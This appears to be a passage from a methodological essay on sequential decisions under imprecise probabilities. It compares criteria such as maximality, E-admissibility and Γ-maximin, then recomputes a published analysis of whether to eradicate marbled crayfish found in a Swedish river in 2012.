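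Maximality and E-admissibility fail only mildly. They may allow an action at a later stage that no surviving plan includes, but they never reject an action there that a surviving plan needs. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, had shown that backward induction can work without full subtree perfectness. This allows an analyst to use the following method, which Kikuti and colleagues turned into an algorithm:

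1. At each of the last choices, apply the criterion to the available actions and keep the survivors.
2. At the choice before, combine each action with every surviving way of continuing.
3. Apply the criterion to these combinations, and repeat until the first choice.

In the coin example, maximality keeps both "bet" and "decline" after each report. Combining them gives the four plans, and the final step removes "never bet". Comparing all the plans at the start would give the same result. Under Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax or interval dominance, the result can differ, because an early step may discard an action that belongs to one of the best plans. Kikuti and colleagues still work backwards under these rules, because they believe a choice should depend only on what can still happen and consider listing every plan impractical for most people and computers.

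The analyst can't save more work by replacing a later choice with its range of expected utilities, at least under maximality or E-admissibility. In the coin example, the bet's expected utility ranges from −1 to 1.1 after either report. An analyst who kept only those ranges would conclude that "always bet" could be worth anything from −1 to 1.1, but it is worth exactly 0.05. The ranges don't show that when a value of y makes the bet bad after one report, it makes the bet good after the other.

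Recording whether the same unknown probability applies at several points in a decision tree can make a large difference. In an example with 12 plans, Kikuti and colleagues find that only three are E-admissible if the same unknown probability applies throughout the tree, but 11 are if it can take a different value at each point. Separate values make the computation easier, however, because the analyst can use linear programs, which took little time for trees with up to about ten uncertain events. The more general method, which multiplies unknown probabilities together, took minutes with five events and often failed to converge. Linear programs can also become very large. If every chance point in a five-level tree has its own event, there are 31 events and more than two billion unknowns, though some techniques avoid handling them all at once.

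Kikuti and colleagues also adapted the method to influence diagrams, a more compact way to represent the same kind of problem. One of their test problems is a standard exercise about an oil prospector. Drilling costs $70,000, and the return is $270,000 with probability 0.2, $120,000 with a probability of 0.3 to 0.35, and otherwise nothing. Drilling without further information has an expected profit of $20,000 to $26,000. The prospector can also pay $10,000 for a seismic test first and drill unless it shows no oil. This plan has an expected profit of $21,750 to $27,230 after the cost of the test. Testing first is the better plan under both Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax, while both plans are acceptable under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility.

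A larger test concerns a farmer who raises a pig for four months. Each month until the sale, the farmer sees the result of an imperfect test for a disease and decides whether to pay for an injection. These are the results when the farmer can use the whole history of tests and injections:

| Criterion | Pig ill at the start with probability 0.1 to 0.2 | Pig ill at the start with probability 0 to 0.5 |
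|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 1 plan, 10 seconds | 1 plan, 16 seconds |
| Interval dominance | 16 plans, 90 seconds | did not finish |
| Maximality | 2 plans, 18 seconds | did not finish |
| E-admissibility | 2 plans, 24 seconds | 7 plans, 585 seconds |

Interval dominance is the easiest of the three screening criteria to apply to a single choice, but it is the slowest here because it rejects so few options at each stage that the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. E-admissibility can finish because it rejects more. When the farmer can use only the latest test result, every criterion finishes in under 25 seconds, even with the wider range.

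The last test shows how badly Γ-maximin can do when an analyst applies it one step at a time, working backwards. The planning problem has 11 yes-or-no actions. Achieving the main goal adds 1,000 to utility, and missing it subtracts 500. Γ-maximin selects a plan whose worst-case expected utility is −55, while E-admissibility selects a single plan with an expected utility between 69 and 330. The Γ-maximin plan is therefore worse even on worst-case expected utility, the only thing the rule is meant to protect.

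### When to fix the plan before the data arrive

The decision maker can often wait. If, after each possible observation, one action is best under every admitted pair of prior and utility function, the plan made up of those actions is also best under every pair. The analyst should therefore update the set of pairs for each possible observation and check whether any observation leaves more than one option open.

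If some do, and there are few enough possible results to list, the decision maker should choose a plan before the data arrive. The analyst should screen whole plans by maximality or E-admissibility, then apply any further rule once, to the plans that survive. In the examples above, Γ-maximin applied this way follows the scanner, takes the bet on the coin and accepts both of Elga's bets. It does none of these things when applied separately at each stage without looking ahead.

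A plan of this kind only helps if the decision maker carries it out. The easiest way to ensure this is to act early, for example by placing the bet before the friend speaks. They can also leave written instructions for whoever will be on duty. Hamel (2026), in *Two-stage decision making with set relations*, shows that when someone else will make the later choice, it is better to leave that person more options if they share the decision maker's aims and fewer if their aims are opposed. A decision maker who can't bind anyone should predict the later choices and pick a first step that leaves no bad combination possible, as accepting Bet A does.

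When there are too many plans to list, the analyst can work backwards from the last decision using maximality or E-admissibility. The analyst can also reduce the number of plans by letting them respond to fewer observations, such as only the latest test result, but this loses any extra information from the earlier tests.

If the data have already arrived and nobody made a plan, the decision maker should update the set and choose from the options it doesn't rule out. Once they know the result, it is hard to work out honestly what they would have planned. Even a good plan shouldn't bind a decision maker who learns something it didn't allow for, such as a fault in the scanner. But they shouldn't abandon the plan just because an observation it did allow for leaves a wide range, since they could have calculated that range in advance.

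## A full case: removing marbled crayfish from a Swedish water system

Marbled crayfish, or marmorkrebs, are all female and reproduce by cloning, so one animal can start a population. Late in 2012, someone who worked in the aquarium trade found 13 of them in the Märstaån, a small river near Stockholm. The following spring, the authorities had to decide whether to try to remove any that were left. Sahlin and colleagues analysed this decision, and their published tables are detailed enough to recompute the results by hand.

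### The find and the test fishing

Bohman, Edsman and colleagues (2013), in *The first Marmorkrebs (Decapoda: Astacida: Cambaridae) in Scandinavia*, confirmed the species from its DNA. The animals came in two sizes, about 35 and 80 mm, so either somebody had emptied an aquarium into the river or the crayfish had already bred there. Nothing blocks their way downstream to Lake Mälaren, which supplies drinking water to two million people. The species can also carry crayfish plague, which kills native crayfish, although tests on nine of the animals found none. On the other hand, the winter was very cold, and marbled crayfish need water of about 20 °C to breed well. Both this species and the signal crayfish, which already lives in the river, are on the EU's list of invasive species, as Bohman, Edsman and Mrugała (2022) note in *Is this a Swedish signal crayfish or an alien marbled crayfish?*

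*Marmorkräftan i Märstaån* (Bohman and Edsman, 2013) describes three rounds of test fishing in May, June and September 2013. Over 2,090 trap-nights, the traps caught 38 signal crayfish but no marbled ones. Electrofishing caught no crayfish, even though signal crayfish were present, because the water was murky and the bottom soft. Experience in Germany also suggested that marbled crayfish enter baited traps less readily than signal crayfish do. Catching no marbled crayfish was therefore only weak evidence that they had gone.

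A reference group of experts and interested organisations had reduced a list of 41 methods to six options. Sahlin and colleagues give these chances of eradication and scores:

| Option | Chance of eradication | Biotic impact | Longevity of impacts | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| II. Remove crayfish by fishing | 0.05 to 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
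| III. Drain the water and pick crayfish out by hand | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| IV. Drain, dredge and sieve | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| V. Drain and use a degradable biocide | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| VI. Drain, raise the pH and pick crayfish out by hand | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A cost score of 4 means the option costs less than 50,000 Swedish kronor, and a feasibility score of 1 means great controversy and a possible conflict with the law. The scores in the table apply if no crayfish remain afterwards. If some do, biotic impact and longevity both fall to 1, while feasibility and cost stay the same.

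### The probability that crayfish were still there

Let θ be the probability that crayfish were still in the river in spring 2013. Sahlin and colleagues use Walley's beta class for θ, with a prior mean t between 0.1 and 0.9 and strength s = 2. If crayfish were present, the test fishing would detect them with probability α, which the experts put between 0.1 and 0.5. False detections were impossible.

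For a given θ, the probability of catching nothing is θ(1 − α) + (1 − θ), or 1 − αθ. The probability that crayfish are present and the fishing misses them is θ(1 − α). The analyst averages both expressions over the prior and divides the second average by the first. Both expressions are linear in θ, so only the prior mean matters:

q = t(1 − α) / (1 − tα)

Here q is the posterior probability of presence. The strength s drops out because the data concern the presence of crayfish in one river, not a series of rivers from which the analyst could learn about θ. The choice of s = 2 therefore does not affect the results.

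The lowest value of q is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, with t = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The highest is 0.81/0.91 = 0.890, with t = 0.9 and α = 0.1. An empty catch lowers the probability of presence under every prior, but it hardly changes the view of someone who was nearly sure that crayfish had survived and thought the traps would probably miss them.

An option with eradication probability β leaves crayfish in the river with probability q(1 − β). For fishing, this probability ranges from 0.053 × 0.75 = 0.04 to 0.890 × 0.95 = 0.85.

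### From lottery answers to eight sets of weights

The study uses an additive utility function with weights k₁ for biotic impact, k₂ for longevity, k₃ for feasibility and k₄ for cost. The scores range from 1 to 4, so utility does too, and the same two outcomes anchor the scale for every set of weights.

Lennart Edsman, one of the paper's three authors and a specialist with more than 30 years' experience of crayfish management, supplied the weights by imprecise swing weighting. He compared outcomes with a reference outcome that scored 2 on biotic impact and 3 on everything else. Of the four changes he considered, he thought the worst was a fall in feasibility from 3 to 1. He then compared each of the other changes with a chance of that fall:

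- A fall in biotic impact from 2 to 1 is as bad as a 35% to 60% chance of it.
- A fall in longevity from 3 to 2 is as bad as a 40% to 50% chance.
- A fall in cost from 3 to 1 is as bad as a 4% to 10% chance.

The fall in feasibility lowers utility by 2k₃, and the fall in biotic impact lowers it by k₁. The first answer therefore means that 0.35 × 2k₃ ≤ k₁ ≤ 0.6 × 2k₃, so k₁ is between 0.7 and 1.2 times k₃. In the same way, k₂ is between 0.8 and 1.0 times k₃. The cost comparison also covers two points of the scale, so k₄ is between 0.04 and 0.1 times k₃. Combining the end points gives eight extreme sets of weights:

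| k₁/k₃ | k₂/k₃ | k₄/k₃ | Biotic impact | Longevity | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.370 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.030 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.395 | 0.263 | 0.329 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.323 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.255 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.036 |
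| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.269 | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.038 |

These agree with the published weights, which Sahlin and colleagues give to two decimal places. Feasibility has about a third of the weight, and cost has almost none.

### The expected utilities

If S is an option's utility when no crayfish remain and L is the loss when some do, its expected utility is

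EU = S − q(1 − β)L

For fishing, S is 4. If crayfish remain, two scores fall from 4 to 1, so L is 3(k₁ + k₂). The lowest expected utility comes from the highest probability that crayfish remain, 0.846, and the first set of weights, under which L is 2.04. This gives 4 − 0.846 × 2.04, or 2.28. The highest comes from a probability of 0.039 and the last set of weights, and is 3.93. The other options work the same way:

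| Option | Probability that crayfish remain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| I. Doing nothing | 0.053 to 0.890 | 2.19 to 3.91 |
| II. Fishing | 0.039 to 0.846 | 2.28 to 3.93 |
| III. Hand-picking | 0.026 to 0.623 | 2.15 to 2.97 |
| IV. Dredging | 0.016 to 0.534 | 1.92 to 2.65 |
| V. Biocide | 0 | 1.61 to 1.70 |
| VI. Raising the pH | 0.011 to 0.267 | 1.58 to 1.77 |

Biocide and raising the pH both have upper bounds below 2.28, the lower bound for fishing, so interval dominance rules out both options, as Sahlin and colleagues found.

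These two rejections don't depend on the chances of eradication. Even if fishing never worked, its utility would be at least 2.19, while raising the pH would have a utility of at most 1.77 if it always worked. The model assumes that biocide always works, yet its utility is at most 1.70. Doing nothing has a utility of at least 1.96 even if crayfish are certainly present, so under Edsman's weights biocide is worse than doing nothing, however likely the crayfish are to be there.

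### Fixing the prior and the detection probability

The ranges for the first four options are wide, mainly because q is so uncertain. Sahlin and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with t and α fixed at each combination of their extreme values. Recomputing the intervals gives:

| t | α | q | Doing nothing | Fishing | Hand-picking | Dredging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 3.89 to 3.91 | 3.90 to 3.93 | 2.95 to 2.97 | 2.50 to 2.65 |
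| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 3.81 to 3.84 | 3.82 to 3.88 | 2.91 to 2.95 | 2.48 to 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 2.33 to 2.58 | 2.42 to 2.94 | 2.22 to 2.53 | 1.97 to 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.890 | 2.19 to 2.46 | 2.28 to 2.84 | 2.15 to 2.49 | 1.92 to 2.30 |

Sahlin and colleagues report that interval dominance now rejects dredging in all four cases, which leaves doing nothing, fishing and hand-picking. The recomputed table gives the same result in the first three cases. In the last, dredging's upper bound of 2.30 is above fishing's lower bound of 2.28, so interval dominance does not reject dredging.

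Simulation error may explain the difference, because Sahlin and colleagues estimated the probabilities from random draws. They report that when t and α are both 0.1, the probability of crayfish after management can exceed the prior of 0.1. This is impossible under the formula for q, because an empty catch lowers the probability to 0.091 before any management. If the estimates for fishing and dredging were each off by 0.009 in opposite directions, dredging's lead would disappear. Rounding the weights to two decimals doesn't remove that lead.

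Dredging ranks above fishing only under an unusual combination of inputs. Only the first of the eight sets of weights allows it, and even with those weights and the most favourable chances of eradication, q must be above 0.873. At the highest value of q, if fishing has a 0.05 probability of success, dredging must have a probability of at least 0.68.

The calculation takes α to be the chance of detection over the whole summer's fishing. If α is instead the chance of detection in each of the three rounds, and the rounds are independent, the highest value of q falls to 0.868 and fishing beats dredging everywhere. But the rounds may not be independent, since crayfish buried in deep mud in May could also have been out of reach in September.

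### Comparing options on the same inputs

Interval dominance keeps doing nothing because its range overlaps the range for fishing, but the two options have identical scores. They differ only in that fishing sometimes removes the crayfish. For the same t, α and weights, the advantage of fishing is

EU(fishing) − EU(doing nothing) = 3qβ(k₁ + k₂)

where β is the chance that fishing succeeds. This is always positive and runs from 0.005 to 0.45. Maximality therefore rejects doing nothing, whatever the prior.

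Fixing t and α isn't enough to show this, because the weights can still differ between the two options. For example, when t = 0.9 and α = 0.1, doing nothing is worth up to 2.46 under the last set of weights, while fishing is worth as little as 2.28 under the first. Under the first set, doing nothing is worth exactly 2.19, which is less than the minimum for fishing.

The same method gives these results for the other options:

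| Comparison | Difference in expected utility |
|---|---|
| Fishing minus doing nothing | 0.005 to 0.45 |
| Fishing minus hand-picking | −0.12 to 0.97 |
| Fishing minus dredging | −0.03 to 1.43 |

Fishing, hand-picking and dredging are each best under some admitted combination, so all three are E-admissible. Sahlin and colleagues instead retain the option of doing nothing and exclude dredging, but they conclude that fishing would have been better than doing nothing.

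### Is interval dominance necessary?

Sahlin and colleagues say they have to use interval dominance because of act-state dependence, where the choice of option affects the probability of a state. Here the state is whether crayfish remain after management. Its probability differs between fishing and biocide, so an analyst can't compare the two options under a single distribution for that state. Troffaes and Sahlin gave the same reason in an earlier version of the example.

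The analyst can still compare the options directly. The choice of option doesn't affect whether crayfish were present before management, the chance of detecting them, or the importance of each attribute. So the analyst can use the same t, α and weights for every option and give each option its own chance of eradication. Each combination of these values gives every option a single expected utility, which is all that maximality and E-admissibility require.

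Sahlin and colleagues already do part of this when they fix t and α, which they compare to paired testing. They don't fix the weights, because they see no straightforward way to refine the uncertainty about values. But the analyst can compare options under the same weights without narrowing their range, by checking the eight extreme sets of weights one at a time.

The eradication probabilities are harder to pair because the experts gave a separate range for each option. Deep mud that makes hand-picking fail, for instance, may also affect dredging. The differences above allow every combination of probabilities from these ranges, so the analyst may keep an option that would be rejected if the experts had judged the probabilities jointly. The analyst has no reason to assume that dredging is always more effective than hand-picking, because the experts weren't sure whether it was.

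### The judgement that would settle the choice

Hand-picking can beat fishing only if q is above 0.796. This requires a prior above 0.81 if α is 0.1, and above 0.89 if α is 0.5. Dredging needs an even higher q. So if the managers could say that the chance of surviving crayfish was no more than 80% before the test fishing, fishing would be better than every other option under all the remaining inputs.

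The people involved probably could have given a narrower range for t. Bohman and Edsman put the chance that the crayfish would survive and be able to reproduce at 10% to 30%. This isn't the same as t, since crayfish that survive without breeding still count as present, but the same report describes the remaining risk after the test fishing as small. If t were at most 0.3, fishing would be worth at least 3.46 and hand-picking at most 2.97, so even interval dominance would reject hand-picking. The wide range for t expresses severe uncertainty, but it also keeps options that the people involved may already have had reason to drop.

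The ranking of fishing above doing nothing is fragile because it depends on their equal cost scores. Setting traps takes more money and effort than not setting them, but a four-point scale is too coarse to show small differences. If fishing cost more than 50,000 kronor and its cost score fell to 3, its utility would drop by between 0.012 and 0.038, which is more than its smallest advantage of 0.005. Doing nothing would then be better under some combinations with a low probability of presence.

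### What the managers did

Sahlin and colleagues record that the managers did nothing, though in practice this included monitoring. Bohman and Edsman recommended informing the public and fishing again at five sites in September 2014. Havs- och vattenmyndigheten, Sweden's marine and water agency, reports in *Marmorkräfta, Procambarus fallax forma virginalis* that repeated control fishing over two years found no more marbled crayfish. Monitoring uses much the same equipment as removal by fishing, so what the managers did falls somewhere between the first two options.

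The drastic options, draining and dredging, couldn't start straight away because they needed permission, which normally took about six months, and nobody had applied. Bohman and Edsman warned that any crayfish could breed and spread before work began. They also found that Sweden had no emergency fund for removing a new invasive species and no clear rule about which authority was responsible.

A second season without a catch, if independent of the first, would have lowered the highest value of q only from 0.890 to 0.879, because α might be just 0.1. If the researchers could show that α was at least 0.5, the highest value after two empty seasons would be 0.69, low enough to rule out both hand-picking and dredging. Better evidence about how well the traps worked would therefore have been more useful than another season of the same trapping.

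The crayfish may all have died in the cold winter, in which case any removal work would have been unnecessary. But the managers couldn't have known this in 2013, so the later absence of crayfish doesn't show that doing nothing was the best choice.

### One expert and a few answers

The weights come from one person, Edsman, who gave a lower and an upper limit for each of three comparisons. He went through the procedure twice, with slightly different levels the first time, and the overall conclusions were the same. But three comparisons are the minimum for four attributes, so there was no extra question to test his answers. For example, he could have compared a one-point loss in biotic impact directly with a one-point loss in longevity, to check whether he agreed that the first is 0.7 to 1.5 times as bad as the second, as his answers imply.

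The questions also don't test whether each one-point change in the biotic impact score matters equally. Edsman compared a score of 2 with a score of 1, and the analysis multiplies that difference by three to value a fall from 4 to 1. If he thought the first steps down from an unharmed river mattered more than the last, the loss from failing to remove the crayfish would be larger than the model assumes.

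Other people might have chosen different weights. The 2013 discussions left some disagreement about how to balance cost, environmental damage and effectiveness, which an analysis of one expert's values can't represent. Edsman's answers put 58% to 68% of the weight on the two ecological attributes. Someone who gave them more than about 75% would prefer biocide to inaction if the crayfish were known to be present. In 2013, all eight assessors in the reference group supported biocide in that situation, although all eight also supported simply informing the public and continuing to monitor.

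The scores matter even more for dredging and hand-picking. Bohman and Edsman gave hand-picking a feasibility score of 2 and dredging a 3, but the later study reverses these scores. Edsman may have changed his view, since several other scores also changed. With the 2013 feasibility scores and all other inputs unchanged, dredging is worth 2.23 to 2.95 and hand-picking 1.85 to 2.66. In the comparison with fixed t and α, interval dominance would then eliminate hand-picking in every case and keep dredging in both cases with t = 0.9. The analysis lets the weights vary but treats the scores as exact, so it doesn't reveal this sensitivity. Sahlin and colleagues note that it could also have used ranges for the scores.

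The source of the eradication probabilities is also unclear. Sahlin and colleagues present them as expert judgements, but Troffaes and Sahlin had used the same bounds four years earlier and called them hypothetical. The upper bounds for the five active options are also identical to the 2013 report's figures for each option's support among the assessors (25, 50, 70, 100 and 80 percent), and support for an option is not the probability that it works. No change to these bounds would reverse the rejections of biocide and raising the pH, but a change might alter the choice among fishing, hand-picking and dredging.

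Finally, the model may understate the harm from an established population. Bohman and colleagues (2013) cite a Swedish Environmental Protection Agency estimate that an established invasive species costs 1.5 to 7 million euros a year. The model's cost attribute covers only the removal method, so doing nothing keeps the top cost score even if crayfish remain. The longevity scale also gives a score of 1 to any harm that lasts longer than a year, whether it ends after two years or never. A new analysis would need wider scales for both attributes and new weights to match.
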